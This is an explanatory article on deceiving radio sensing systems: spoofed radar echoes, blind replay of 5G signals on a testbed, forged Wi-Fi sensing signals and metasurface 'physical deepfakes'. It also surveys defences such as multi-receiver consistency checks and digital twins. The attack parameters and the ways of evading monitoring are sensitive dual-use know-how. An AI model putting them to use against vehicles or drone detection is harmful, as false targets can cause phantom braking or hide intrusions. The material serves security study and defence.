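# Deceiving machine-learned radio sensing: false reflections and their physical consequences

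## How radio sensing works and where deception can enter

Radio sensing detects objects, motion or people from how they change or reflect radio signals. Radar is the oldest kind. A car radar uses reflections to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead, a Wi-Fi router can detect someone walking into a room, and mobile-phone masts can now track a drone that isn't connected to the network. When one network uses the same signal to carry data and sense its surroundings, engineers call this integrated sensing and communication (ISAC). In many of these systems, the final stage is a learned perception model, which is trained to identify objects, positions or activities from radio measurements.

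An attacker can deceive such systems by creating a false target, which is an object the system reports although nothing is there, or by masking a real object so that the system misses it. The usual method is a spoofed reflection, a signal the attacker produces that the receiver mistakes for a genuine echo. The consequences depend on what acts on the system's report. A false target in front of a car can cause phantom braking, in which the car automatically brakes for an obstacle that does not exist, while a false target over an airport may only waste a security team's time. The published evidence on civil systems comes mainly from researchers working with theory, simulation, laboratory equipment and sometimes real roads, so most of it demonstrates weaknesses rather than documenting actual attacks.

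### Distance, speed and direction

Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. If an echo comes back after a delay τ, the object that reflected it is at distance d = c·τ/2, where c is the speed of light and the division by 2 accounts for the trip out and back. A delay of one microsecond therefore means a distance of 150 metres. A car 5 metres ahead returns its echo after only 33 nanoseconds. Such a short delay is awkward to time directly, so much of the engineering described below converts it into something easier to measure.

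A radio sensor measures speed using the Doppler effect. An object moving towards the sensor compresses the wave it reflects, which raises the frequency, while an object moving away lowers it. The shift is 2v/λ, where v is the object's speed along the line to the sensor and λ is the wavelength. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radar, the wavelength is 3.9 mm, so an object approaching at 10 m/s shifts the echo by about 5.1 kHz. At 3.5 GHz, a common 5G frequency, the same object shifts it by only about 230 Hz. An object moving at right angles to the line produces no shift at any speed.

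To measure direction, the receiver needs several antennas in a row. A wave arriving at an angle reaches one antenna slightly before the next, and this lag appears as a difference in phase, the wave's position in its cycle. With antennas half a wavelength apart, a wave from 30 degrees off straight ahead arrives a quarter of a cycle later at each successive antenna. A receiver with more antennas can measure the direction more precisely.

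The sensor infers distance, speed and direction from the timing and phase of the returning wave, so whoever controls these controls much of what it infers. A device that holds a radar signal for an extra microsecond before sending it back adds 150 m to the apparent distance. A device that steadily advances the phase of the signal it returns makes a stationary object appear to move. Direction is usually harder to forge from a single spot, because the wave still arrives from the attacker's device.

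In monostatic sensing, the transmitter and receiver are in one place, as in a car radar. In bistatic sensing they are apart, as when a router transmits and a laptop measures. ETSI's *Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026), the European publication of the mobile standards body 3GPP's requirements for 5G sensing, uses the same terms and adds multistatic sensing for several transmitters and receivers. A bistatic delay gives the length of the whole path from transmitter to object to receiver, so the object could be anywhere on an ellipse with the two devices at its foci. Finding its position on the ellipse requires a direction or a third device. The two devices also need a common clock, since an error of 10 nanoseconds between them appears as 3 m of extra path. A monostatic sensor avoids the clock problem but must listen while it transmits, and its own signal leaks into its receiver. Thapa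 and Nepal (2026), in *Security in the Era of Perceptive Networks*, a review of ISAC security, identify this self-interference as an opening for attackers who inject precisely timed false targets.

### The swept-frequency signal of car radar

Most car radars transmit a frequency-modulated continuous wave (FMCW), a tone whose frequency climbs steadily and then starts again. Each climb is a sweep, or chirp. By the time the echo of a given moment returns, the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. The radar mixes the outgoing and incoming waves, and a filter keeps only the difference between their frequencies, the beat frequency f. If the sweep climbs at a rate S, then f = S·τ, and since τ = 2R/c for an object at range R,

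R = c·f/(2S).

Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation from the waveforms in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, a survey of attacks on radio sensing. For a sweep of 30 MHz per microsecond and a beat frequency of 1 MHz, the range is (3 × 10⁸ × 10⁶)/(2 × 3 × 10¹³) = 5 m. The sweep climbs by 1 MHz during the 33-nanosecond round trip, and a cheap digitiser can easily measure a 1 MHz tone. Objects at different distances produce different tones at the same time, and a Fourier transform, the standard tool for splitting a signal into its frequencies, separates them.

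A radar can learn little about speed from a single sweep. The 5.1 kHz Doppler shift of the earlier example does add to the beat frequency, but it changes the computed range by less than 3 cm, and the radar cannot tell whether distance or motion caused the change. So it sends a series of sweeps and compares them. If the sweeps are 50 microseconds apart, a plausible interval, an object approaching at 10 m/s moves half a millimetre between them. This is far too little to change the measured range, but it shortens the round trip by a millimetre, about a quarter of the wavelength, which shifts the phase of the tone by about a quarter of a cycle. A second Fourier transform, taken across the sweeps, converts this phase change into a speed, and a third, taken across the antennas, gives the angle.

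The first two transforms produce a range-Doppler map, a grid showing how much reflected energy arrives from each distance and at each speed. A moving car appears as a bright patch. For a radar at rest, walls and parked vehicles appear at zero speed. The radar must then separate objects from noise. The classic method is a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, which sets its threshold from the energy in neighbouring cells of the map. An attacker who adds energy to those cells can raise the threshold that a real object must exceed.

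FMCW radar is attractive to spoofers because its sweeps repeat, so an attacker who has listened to a few can predict the next. An attacker who only receives and re-sends the signal can make a false target appear only at their own distance or farther, because the copy always leaves after the original arrives. Predicting the sweep removes this limit, since the attacker can transmit early and place a false target between the radar and their device.

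### The many-carrier signal of 5G and Wi-Fi

5G and modern Wi-Fi use orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM). The transmitter splits its band into hundreds or thousands of narrow carriers, called subcarriers, and sends a separate symbol on each one. A symbol is a chosen amplitude and phase, written as a single complex number. The surroundings change both as the signal travels to the receiver. If X is the symbol sent on one subcarrier, Y the symbol received and H the effect of the surroundings, then Y = H·X plus noise.

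Some of the symbols are reference signals, or pilots, which carry no data and whose values the receiver knows beforehand. The receiver divides the received pilot Y by the known pilot X to get the channel estimate, H ≈ Y/X. This estimate, also called channel state information, measures how the surroundings altered the signal. Ordinary communication depends on it because the receiver must undo the distortion before it can read the data. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026) explains that Wi-Fi receivers estimate the channel for every packet. Common chipsets pass these estimates on to software, which can also use them for sensing.

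The receiver works out distance from how the signal's phase changes across subcarriers. A path with delay τ shifts the phase of each subcarrier by Δf·τ cycles relative to its neighbour, where Δf is the subcarrier spacing. At a spacing of 30 kHz, a delay of one microsecond gives a shift of 0.03 of a cycle, or about 11 degrees, per subcarrier. A Fourier transform across the subcarriers converts this phase change into a delay, and another across successive symbols gives the Doppler shift. The result is again a range-Doppler map. For a monostatic sensor with bandwidth B, the range resolution is c/(2B), which is 1.5 m for a 100 MHz mobile signal and 15 cm for a car radar that sweeps 1 GHz.

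A monostatic base station has a copy of everything it sent, including data, and can divide all of it out of the received signal. A receiver elsewhere has only the reference signals and whatever data it manages to decode. 3GPP's current study aims to evaluate how well single base stations detect drones, with existing 5G waveforms and reference signals as the baseline, according to *Evaluation assumptions and performance evaluation for ISAC* (2026), a contribution to 3GPP from the French research school EURECOM.

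That choice saves money, but it also helps attackers. The structure of the reference signals is in public standards, so an attacker can compute what an echo of them should look like. Thapa and Nepal say that standardised, predictable waveforms such as OFDM leave systems highly vulnerable to spoofing. They base this judgement on the literature, and the word "highly" needs support from experiments, but they are right that predictability makes spoofing easier. They propose drawing the reference patterns from pseudo-random sequences and exchanging the starting values securely. This would stop an attacker from preparing an echo in advance, but not from receiving the signal and returning it late.

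### Adding a path to the channel

A channel estimate is a sum over every path from transmitter to receiver. Kortz and colleagues write it as a static part, which holds the direct path and the reflections off walls, plus an event part, which holds the reflections off whatever the system is trying to sense. An attacker contributes one more term:

H = H_static + H_event + H_attacker.

The receiver measures only the sum of the signals arriving along all paths, and that sum carries no label showing which signals came off a person's chest and which came off the attacker's equipment.

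A programmable metasurface, also called a reconfigurable intelligent surface, can supply the extra term. This panel generates no radio signal of its own, but its elements can electronically change how they reflect radio waves. In the common design, each element either reflects the wave unchanged or inverts it, a phase change of 180 degrees. A panel with 256 of these elements has 2²⁵⁶ possible settings. The reflections from all the elements add up at the receiver, strengthening or cancelling one another. By changing settings quickly, a stationary panel can produce a reflection that varies over time like one from a moving object.

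Network engineers want metasurfaces for steering signals around corners and filling gaps in coverage. Commercial versions exist, and metasurfaces are candidates for 6G networks. An attacker can use one to add signal paths but cannot remove the static ones. A more serious limit is that the attacker has to find out how each setting of the metasurface changes the channel at someone else's receiver.

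### From physical event to inference

The physics so far ends with a measurement, which a sensing system must then interpret. The stages of the whole process determine what an attacker has to fool. Kortz and colleagues describe a chain with five links, which applies to cameras and lidar as well as radio. A physical event changes a signal, the receiver turns the signal into a measurement, processing extracts features, and an inference function identifies the event.

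| Stage | Car radar | Wi-Fi sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A pedestrian steps into the road | A person walks through a room |
| Signal | Echoes of each sweep at the antennas | The direct wave plus all reflections |
| Measurement | Digitised beat signals | Channel estimates from successive packets |
| Features | Range-Doppler map, detections, angles | Doppler shifts, changes in strength over time |
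| Inference | "Pedestrian", with position and speed | "Walking" |

Measurements go through several conventional processing steps before they reach a trained model. Raw measurements contain hardware noise and interference, and the clocks in cheap devices distort the phase. Han and colleagues list the usual corrections: filters that keep only the useful band, principal component analysis (a statistical method that separates the main pattern in the data from the noise), and phase calibration. Fourier transforms follow, and radar processing often adds a detector and a point cloud, which is a set of detected points in space. None of these steps is learned, and an engineer can write down exactly what each one does to its input.

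In the last stage, a model learns from many examples to associate processed measurements with the labels people have given them. A classifier learns which patterns go with a car, a cyclist or a fall, while a regression model learns to output a number such as a breathing rate. Designers can also skip some of the processing and give a neural network data that is closer to raw, so that it learns to extract features itself.

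A model trained in this way learns what walking tends to look like in the data. If every training example is genuine, the model has never had to distinguish real echoes from forged ones, so there is no reason to expect that it can tell whether a person caused the pattern it detects.

### Three levels of success

Suppose an attacker wants a Wi-Fi system to report someone walking through an empty room. M′ is the measurement the attacker causes, and M* is the one a real walker would have caused. Φ is the processing that extracts features, and g is the final inference. Kortz and colleagues distinguish three levels at which the deception can succeed, from weakest to strongest.

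At the inference level, g(Φ(M′)) = g(Φ(M*)). The system gives the answer the attacker wants, even if the underlying data look nothing like a person walking.

At the feature level, Φ(M′) ≈ Φ(M*), meaning that features such as Doppler shifts match those of a real walker. Other properties of the measurement may still be wrong, and a system that checked them would detect the error. The attacker also has to know which features the victim's system uses.

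A forgery at the measurement level satisfies D(M′, M*) ≤ δ, where D is the distance between two measurements and δ is a tolerance based on the receiver's precision. Because the whole measurement matches, the attacker doesn't need to know anything about Φ or g. Kortz and colleagues call such a forgery a physical deepfake.

These levels separate two attacks that are easy to confuse. An adversarial example is an input altered to exploit a weakness in a trained model and make it give a wrong answer. The altered measurement stays close to the real one and still contains evidence of what is really there. A better model would use that evidence, so training on altered inputs is a reasonable defence to try. A reproduced measurement contains evidence of an event that did not happen. Even a perfect model would detect that event, because that is the correct answer given the data.

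If M′ equals M* to within the receiver's precision, no classifier, anomaly detector or plausibility check that uses only that measurement can reliably tell them apart, because any function returns the same output for the same input. Retraining does not change this. A defence needs additional information, which could come from a second receiver in another position, a camera, a change in the transmitted signal that the attacker could not foresee, or measurements stored from before the forgery began.

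The argument is conclusive only for a complete match, and how close an attacker can come has to be tested by experiment. An attacker must match more values at once when there are more antennas and subcarriers, and must match them more precisely when the receiver is less noisy. Kortz and colleagues found in their laboratory that these two factors determined how difficult the attack was. Their definition also assumes that nothing else moves during the attack, so forging a reflection is easier in an empty room than in a busy one.

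Many deceptions do not fit any one level. A delayed copy of a radar sweep creates a peak in the range-Doppler map where a real vehicle would, and this works even if the radar uses no trained model. But other parts of the measurement may not match a real vehicle. The power of a genuine echo rises sixteenfold when the distance halves, so a radar that checks for this can detect a false vehicle that appears to approach at constant signal strength. A radar can also check for a false vehicle whose direction never matches its supposed path. The data may allow such checks even if deployed systems do not make them.

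### Why encryption does not authenticate an echo

Mobile networks already encrypt traffic and authenticate devices, but these measures don't protect sensing. Message authentication attaches a code to a string of bits, and a receiver with the right key can use it to confirm that the bits came from the claimed sender and that nobody has changed them. The information in an echo comes from what happened to the wave on the way, which the code doesn't cover: how late it arrived, how far its frequency shifted, and which direction it came from.

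An attacker can falsify a distance measured by radio without changing the data the signal carries. Suppose a base station sends an encrypted, authenticated packet and listens for its reflection. If the attacker captures the wave and returns it one microsecond late with every bit intact, the packet passes every cryptographic check, but the measured distance is 150 m too long. A metasurface can reflect the wave without capturing it, keeping the codes valid while giving the wave a phase the attacker chooses.

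Some protocols can securely establish a maximum distance to a device, but they require the device to answer a challenge using a secret key. Radio sensing is meant to detect objects that take no part in such an exchange, such as pedestrians and intruding drones. These objects have no key, so the protocols can't verify their distance.

The 5G requirements published by ETSI call for encryption and integrity protection of sensing data and results "to protect the data inside the 5G system". This stops someone from tampering with a measurement after the receiver has made it. A false echo enters earlier, at the antenna, so the system would protect the resulting false measurement just as it would a true one. Thapa and Nepal, comparing ISAC with conventional cybersecurity, also conclude that encryption cannot validate the integrity of physically manipulated signals.

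The same requirements limit errors. For detecting and tracking objects, they allow false alarms of 2 to 5 per cent, depending on the category of service, and missed detections of at most 5 per cent. The definitions treat both as probabilities, which suits noise and clutter. These probabilities are a poor guide to deliberately produced echoes, because an attacker can choose the time and place and repeat whatever worked.

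### Network sensing in late 2026

Car radar is an everyday product, but sensing by communication networks is at an earlier stage, with Wi-Fi somewhat ahead of mobile networks. Home security products that use Wi-Fi sensing are already on sale. The IEEE, the engineering association that standardises Wi-Fi, published its sensing amendment, 802.11bf, on 26 September 2025. It covers licence-exempt bands between 1 and 7.125 GHz and above 45 GHz (IEEE, 2025).

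3GPP develops mobile network standards in numbered releases, and *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026) describes their status as of April 2026. On the radio side, Release 19 gave sensing a channel model, which is an agreed way to simulate how echoes behave, but no working procedure. Accounts of Release 20 differ slightly. *ETSI ISAC ISG* (Mourad, 2026), a presentation by the chair of ETSI's sensing group, includes 5G sensing specifications in its timeline for that release. However, Chen's list of the release's radio features omits sensing, and the objective EURECOM quotes is for a study. The radio part therefore looks unfinished, and the 5G protocol freeze is due in March 2027. The first 6G specifications belong to Release 21, which has a proposed protocol freeze date of December 2028. The ETSI group's work items include security.

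De Looper's *Network sensing* (2026) reports that in July 2026 AT&T and Ericsson tracked an unconnected drone at up to 6 km from three commercial 5G sites without new hardware. In November, Ericsson (2026) announced a product, with the first commercial pilots planned for 2027 and wider use from 2028. The pilots will offer sensing only, according to EconoTimes' *Ericsson Plans 2027 Commercial Pilots for 5G Drone Detection* (2026), and Ericsson gave no exact range or positioning error for the system. One of its demonstrations, in Kraków, used industrial spectrum for the sensing and a mobile operator's 5G network only to carry the data, which is easier to organise than sensing in the operator's own band.

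Radio sensing is easier in open sky than among buildings, which block the direct view and add reflections of their own. Mollén (2026), a researcher at Ericsson, lists limited line of sight and interference among the remaining problems. Varshney, Blandino and colleagues (2026), most of them at the US standards institute NIST, also warn in *Multi-TRP Assisted UAV Detection in 3GPP 5G-Advanced ISAC Network* that what a network can observe depends on the scenario, which may limit deployment. The Korean operator KT and Nokia ran their trial at an urban research site among buildings, trees and moving vehicles, where they detected drones and tracked their flight paths, according to Telecompaper's *KT and Nokia demonstrate 5G base station drone detection in urban areas*.

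These products use trained models from the start. Lockheed Martin (2026) demonstrated NetSense near Miami in July, using Verizon's 5G spectrum. The system applies AI to disturbances in the radio signal to detect drones, predict their flight paths and send alerts automatically. The company planned pilots for the second half of 2026 and early 2027, and general availability during 2027. Its announcement describes a live demonstration in a busy urban area but gives no false-alarm rate and mentions no test against deliberately false echoes.

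## A 5G signal received and replayed: false targets on a working testbed

An attacker can fake a reflection without understanding the signal, by receiving it and retransmitting it slightly later. The method has long been known in radar and satellite navigation. Researchers on mobile networks mostly discounted it because a 5G signal carries data alongside the pilots, and they expected a strong, delayed copy of both to break the connection and expose the attacker. Bartoletti, Focarelli and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Practical Blind Full-Frame Replay Attacks on OFDM-Based ISAC Systems*, first in simulation and then in an indoor laboratory with a working 5G network and an ordinary phone.

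### Why the copy passes for an echo

Number the subcarriers k and the successive symbols m. An echo with delay τ and Doppler shift f turns the transmitted symbol X into

Y = α · X · e^(−j2πkΔfτ) · e^(j2πmTf),

where α is the strength of the echo, Δf the subcarrier spacing and T the time from one symbol to the next. The two exponentials are the phase changes from which the receiver works out distance and speed.

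A device that delays the wave by a fixed time and then shifts its frequency slightly produces the same two changes. The delay rotates the phase in proportion to k, and the frequency shift rotates it in proportion to m. The receiver divides by X as usual and finds values of α, τ and f that describe a moving object. This τ is the sum of the travel time to the attacker's device, the delay the device adds, and the travel time from the device to the receiver.

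Because X cancels, the attacker does not need to know it, which is why Bartoletti and colleagues call the attack blind. The copy contains the pilots, the encrypted data and the synchronisation signals, all in the right order, so the receiver's software processes it as it would a real echo. Earlier designs had the attacker demodulate the signal, edit it and rebuild it within a fraction of a symbol, and a whole symbol lasts only tens of microseconds.

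The Fourier transforms that produce the range-Doppler map are linear, so the transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms. The map under attack is therefore

P = P₀ + Ψ + Z,

where P₀ holds the true echoes, Ψ the injected ones, and Z the noise. Part of Z is the receiver's own noise, and part is noise that the attacker's device picked up, amplified and sent on with the copy. The true echoes are still in the map. To mask them, the attacker has to swamp them: a strong false peak spills energy into other cells, and it also raises the threshold of a CFAR detector.

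The copy behaves exactly like one more echo only if it arrives soon enough. Each OFDM symbol begins with a repeat of its own ending, called the cyclic prefix, and echoes delayed by less than the prefix's duration do not disturb the next symbol. With 30 kHz between subcarriers, the standard prefix lasts about 2.3 microseconds. A later copy overlaps the next symbol and acts partly as interference. Bartoletti and colleagues varied the prefix and the delay on their testbed and found that delay alone did not break the connection, which failed only when they raised the copy's power far enough.

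### Two real targets in simulation

The simulated base station transmitted at 3.5 GHz with a bandwidth of 100 MHz. A phone received its data and looked for targets, so the sensing was bistatic (the transmitter and receiver were in different places). Two real targets moved at 5 m/s, each with a radar cross-section (a measure of how strongly an object reflects) of 1 m². The paths from the base station to the phone by way of the targets were 244 m and 336 m long. An attacker 20, 40 or 80 m from the phone replayed the signal with a random delay and frequency shift. A strict CFAR detector, with an expected seven false alarms per million maps, then searched each map for targets. None of these experiments used a learned perception model, though such a model would receive a map like this as input.

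The attacker's amplification, or gain, is measured in decibels (dB), and each additional 10 dB multiplies the power by ten. With the attacker 20 m from the phone, the detector found the true targets 98% of the time at a gain of 10 dB, 54% at 25 dB and 10% at 30 dB. The attack weakened with distance, and from 80 m a gain of 30 dB still left about half the true detections.

At gains below about 20 dB, the device adds a false target to the map beside the real ones. At 25 to 30 dB, the real ones disappear. At the highest gain, the detector often reported only the false target, but it also often reported nothing, so the attacker does not fully control what remains. Sending two delayed copies usually produced two false targets, but a few runs gave six detections, four of them false.

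The attack caused no bit errors in the simulated data link at gains below 55 dB, but errors became severe at 70 to 80 dB. The attacker could therefore mask targets over a gain range of about 30 dB, a factor of a thousand in power, without causing any bit errors.

The window exists because echoes are so faint. If the direct path is 200 m long and a 1 m² object is 122 m from both ends, the object's echo arrives about 70,000 times weaker than the direct signal, assuming equal antennas and a clear view. A replayed copy can be hundreds of times stronger than that echo and still be much weaker than the signal that carries the data.

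The simulated link could have zero bit errors despite considerable interference, however, because it used fixed modulation with error correction and retransmission. A real phone reports its signal quality long before wrong bits get through, and the testbed shows how much that quality can drop.

### A target at 1,150 metres in a laboratory

The testbed consisted of a commercial base station and core network, an off-the-shelf phone, and two software-defined radios, whose signal processing can be reprogrammed. One radio acted as the sensing receiver and the other as the attacker. 5G has no dedicated sensing signal yet, so the receiver used the positioning reference signal, which base stations send to help phones locate themselves.

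Without the attack, the map showed the direct path at zero distance and a weaker, stationary reflection at about 7 m. With the attack, a new target appeared at a bistatic range of about 1,150 m, apparently moving at 5 m/s. The attacker's radio had delayed the signal by about 3.9 microseconds and shifted it by 100 Hz.

The reported distance agrees with the delay to within about 20 m. The map measures extra path compared with the direct signal, so the delay is not divided by two, which gives 3 × 10⁸ m/s × 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ s = 1,170 m. The attacker was 1.5 m from the base station and 0.5 m from the phone, and the phone was 2 m from the base station, so the detour through the attacker's position added practically nothing. The 20 m difference corresponds to less than 0.07 microseconds, and rounding can account for it. For the speed, f = 2v/λ gives 4.3 m/s at 3.5 GHz, close to the reported figure.

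The false target's delay was fixed, so its Doppler shift indicated a steady speed while its position stayed the same, a mismatch that the map alone does not show. A real object with that Doppler shift would change its path length by about 86 m in ten seconds, and a 100 MHz signal can resolve about 3 m of path. Software that tracked the target for even a second or two could detect the mismatch. Bartoletti and colleagues propose checking whether distance and Doppler shift agree, but they did not test this. An attacker who changed the delay in step with the false speed would pass the check.

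A replay always arrives after the original signal, and the attacker's electronics add further delay, so there is a minimum delay, which limits where false targets can appear. According to *Resilience of 5G Positioning* (Zanini, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the testbed's builders, a radio that sends the signal to an ordinary computer and takes it back needs about half a millisecond, in which light travels 150 km. Processing the signal inside the radio cut the delay to 3.965 microseconds, the shortest Zanini obtained, which corresponds to 1,188 m of path. Longer delays are easy to produce, and Zanini also recorded one of 16.8 microseconds, or 5 km.

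With this equipment, a false target cannot appear at a bistatic range of less than about 1.2 km. For a monostatic sensor, the minimum is half that, about 590 m beyond the attacker's position. A system that watches a room or a road junction could ignore anything so distant, but one that looks for drones several kilometres away could not. The simulated maps end at 700 m, so their false targets are closer than the laboratory radio could have put them. Bartoletti and colleagues expect the hardware to improve, and a faster relay is physically possible.

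### When the receiver sets its clock by the replay

Without a shared clock, a bistatic receiver has to find its own zero point for measuring distance. It compares the received signal with the known reference signal, takes the peak where the two match as the direct path, and measures every other distance from that peak. If the replayed copy is strong enough, the receiver picks the copy's peak instead and measures every distance from the wrong point.

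In Zanini's example, the copy lags the direct path by 1,170 m. A real object with 1,500 m of extra path then appears at 330 m. The echo from an object with 500 m of extra path seems to arrive before the direct signal, which is impossible, so the receiver masks or discards it. All real targets nearer than the false one disappear in this way, and all those beyond it appear closer than they are.

The measured speeds also shift. Two separate devices never have perfectly matched oscillators, so the receiver estimates the difference in frequency from the direct path and subtracts it. Once the receiver has locked on to the copy, it treats the attacker's 100 Hz shift as an oscillator mismatch and subtracts it from every path. The false path then appears stationary, and the walls acquire a Doppler shift of 100 Hz in the opposite direction.

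Capturing the timing reference is more serious than adding one false target, because a single device then corrupts the whole map. It is also harder, because the copy has to be stronger than the direct-path signal, not just stronger than an echo. On the testbed, the false target at 1,150 m appeared with the attacker's transmitter at a gain of 48 dB, while Zanini's example of capture used 60 dB. A monostatic sensor is immune to this failure because it takes its timing from its own transmitter, though it can still receive false echoes.

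The laboratory also contained no moving object for the attacker to hide or displace. In the experiment, the receiver locked on to the wrong peak, but the conclusions about how this affects true targets come from geometric reasoning, and the masking percentages come from simulation.

The laboratory setup spans only two metres, which also makes the attack easier. According to a condition given by Bartoletti and colleagues, the power gain needed for the copy to overtake the direct signal grows with the square of r₁r₂/r₀, where r₁ is the distance from transmitter to attacker, r₂ from attacker to receiver, and r₀ from transmitter to receiver. In the laboratory, r₁r₂/r₀ is 0.375 m. With a base station 200 m from the receiver and an attacker between them, 20 m from the receiver, it is 18 m. With the same antennas and a clear line of sight, the attacker would then need about 2,300 times as much amplification,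 or 34 dB more. More amplification makes it harder for a device to keep its own transmission out of its own receiver, which Zanini counts as one of the two main difficulties of the attack. An attack in a street may still be possible, but the experiment did not demonstrate one.

### What the phone noticed

A sudden attack at high power isn't stealthy, because signal quality and download speed drop at once. In one of Zanini's earlier tests with nearly the same equipment, the power the phone received jumped by about 13 dB. Bartoletti and colleagues, who describe the attack as stealthy, therefore tried a gradual version, raising the attacker's power one step every 15 seconds.

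The phone's received power then stayed within 4 dB of its normal value, but its signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), which compares the wanted signal with everything else, fell as the attacker's gain rose. The SINR began at 21 dB, where the wanted signal is about 126 times as strong as the rest. It dropped to 20 dB at the lowest attacker gain of 30 dB, 13 dB at a gain of 40, 5 dB at 47 and −5 dB at 60, where the wanted signal is about a third as strong as the rest. The download slowed in steps and the network switched to a slower, more robust modulation, but the phone stayed connected.

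These figures show that the attack avoids the abrupt loss of service that would trigger a simple alarm, but not that it is stealthy. At the gain where the false target appeared on the published map, the phone had already lost about 16 dB. By the end of the ramp, it had lost 26 dB in roughly two and a half minutes. Such a change might occur on a bus, but not when the phone is lying still two metres from a base station, so a monitor that stored the normal value would detect it. Zanini writes that a simple check for changes in SINR would be enough to detect the basic attack.

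A false target may not need that much power. The attack barely affected the phone at 30 dB, and a receiver that adds up many pilots can pick out a faint copy of the signal. If a usable false target appears at such a low gain, the claim of stealth holds for false targets but not for capture. The published map was made at 48 dB, so it doesn't show whether one does.

In the reverse direction, the base station was the sensing receiver and measured a reference signal from the phone. At an attacker gain of 44 dB, a second, delayed peak appeared, and the reference signal's signal-to-noise ratio was 10.9 dB. The ratio fell to −7.1 dB at 48 dB of gain, then recovered to 0.4 dB at 52 dB because the base station had treated the copy as a better channel and switched its timing to it. Upload speed also dropped sharply and then climbed again as the attacker's gain increased. An operator who monitored only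 connection quality would see it improve as the attacker took control of the timing.

A trained detector can pick up subtler signs. For the related problem of locating phones, Zanini tested a Gaussian mixture model in simulation. The model learns the usual combinations of arrival time and signal strength from clean data and flags unusual ones. With a clear line of sight and a replay delay of 1% of a symbol, it caught every attack at a gain of 70 dB, 66% at 60 dB and only 15% at 50 dB. It also raised a false alarm on 3.6% of clean measurements, which would be a nuisance in a network that measures continuously.

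In *Dual Correlation-Based Sensing Spoofer Detection in ISAC Systems*, Iqbal, Bilal Janjua and colleagues (2026) propose another detector. It uses two correlations and is designed for systems that transmit sensing and communication signals at different powers.

### An attacker on Wi-Fi who listens first

An attacker who replays a signal blindly needs no knowledge of it but gives up control. *OFDM-based JCAS under Attack* (Yildirim, Keskin and colleagues, 2025) studies a Wi-Fi attacker who uses knowledge of the signal to gain control. (JCAS, joint communication and sensing, is another name for ISAC.) Before two Wi-Fi devices start sensing, they agree over the air on settings such as the bandwidth, the number of antennas and the interval between measurements. This exchange is unprotected, so the attacker overhears it. The training symbols that the devices then use for channel estimation are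 in the published standard.

An attacker who has both does not need to copy anything. In the model of Yildirim and colleagues, the attacker first chooses the range-Doppler map that the victim should see, with a reference peak at zero and a false target at any distance and speed. The attacker then runs the radar processing backwards to turn this map into a channel, and transmits the standard training symbols as if they had passed through it. The victim's receiver synchronises to the strongest peak, so if the forged signal is stronger, its reference peak becomes the zero point.

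The attacker builds the signal in advance and can send it early, so the delay floor disappears. If the forged signal arrives before the genuine one, the receiver collects its fixed number of samples, stops, and never processes the genuine signal. If it arrives too late, the receiver has already finished and the attack fails. A receiver that knows roughly how far away its partner is could accept signals only within a narrow time window, which would stop the early forgery but not one that overlaps the genuine signal.

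| | Blind replay on 5G | Constructed signal on Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must know | Nothing about the signal's structure | Sensing parameters and standard training symbols |
| Where a false target can appear | Only beyond the relay's own delay | At any chosen distance |
| Effect of encrypting the sensing setup | None | Makes the parameters harder to learn |
| Main difficulty | Short delay, and power without disruption | Timing the transmission |

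Protecting the setup messages would hinder the Wi-Fi attacker but not stop a patient one, since Yildirim and colleagues point out that an attacker can also recover the parameters, with more work, from the sensing signals themselves. Their attacker also has to know that the victim uses range-Doppler processing, and a victim using another method would require a different forgery.

Bartoletti and colleagues write that nobody had demonstrated the more elaborate kind of attack in a realistic setting, but Yildirim and colleagues had already run experiments with software-defined radios, which they report confirmed their jamming strategies. Bartoletti's group added a live 5G connection, which let them measure the damage to sensing and to data together.

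### Comparing echoes at separated receivers

The first defence Bartoletti and colleagues recommend is to compare measurements from several receivers in different places. They did not test it, but the geometry behind it is sound.

Suppose two receivers are 400 m apart and share a clock, and an attacker wants them to report a drone 300 m from the first and 500 m from the second. A real drone's echo would travel 200 m farther to the second receiver and arrive there 667 nanoseconds later. If the attacker transmits from midway between the receivers, the signal reaches both at the same moment. Holding the signal longer delays both arrivals equally, so no choice of delay produces the 667-nanosecond difference. The difference in arrival times depends on the attacker's position, so it also helps to locate the attacker's device.

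Signal strength gives a second clue. A real object reflects more strongly in some directions than others, so separated receivers get echoes of different strengths, a pattern that is hard to imitate with one transmitter. Radar engineers have used such differences for years, and *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) cites several methods for distinguishing real targets from false ones with multiple receivers.

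Spreading out the receivers makes jamming harder, because the attacker must disrupt several links at once. *Cell-Free Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026) notes that it also requires tight coordination and precise synchronisation, which is the usual objection. Catching a replay requires less precise clocks, because an error of a few metres is small compared with the 200 m inconsistency in the example. It is harder to decide what to do when only one receiver reports a target. The target may be a replay aimed at that receiver alone, or a real drone that a building hides from the others, so a network that requires agreement will miss some real drones. An attacker with several devices, or with a separate beam and delay for each receiver, could also try to make the false target consistent across all of them.

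*Cooperative ISAC under spoofing attacks* (Ali, Blefari Melazzi and Bartoletti, 2025) calculates a theoretical bound on the location error of a network that is under attack but operates as if it were not. Cooperation between sensors reduced the error significantly. This result concerns accuracy under attack, and a network's error could shrink without the network detecting the attack.

A more direct test came in November 2026, in a ray-tracing simulation that uses wall reflections instead of extra receivers. *Physical Sensing Verification for Cognitive ISAC against UAV Spoofing via Digital Twins* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) starts from a proof that a single base station cannot expose a well-matched relay by steering its beam along the line of sight. The relay stands on the line to the claimed drone, so its copy looks right from every beam. But a real drone also produces an echo off nearby buildings.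 With a drone at 60 m, a relay at 30 m and a wall 15 m to the side, the drone's wall echo arrives from 26.6 degrees, while the relay's arrives from 45 degrees and 17.8 nanoseconds later. The base station looks for the genuine wall echo where a digital twin, a geometric model of the street, predicts it should be.

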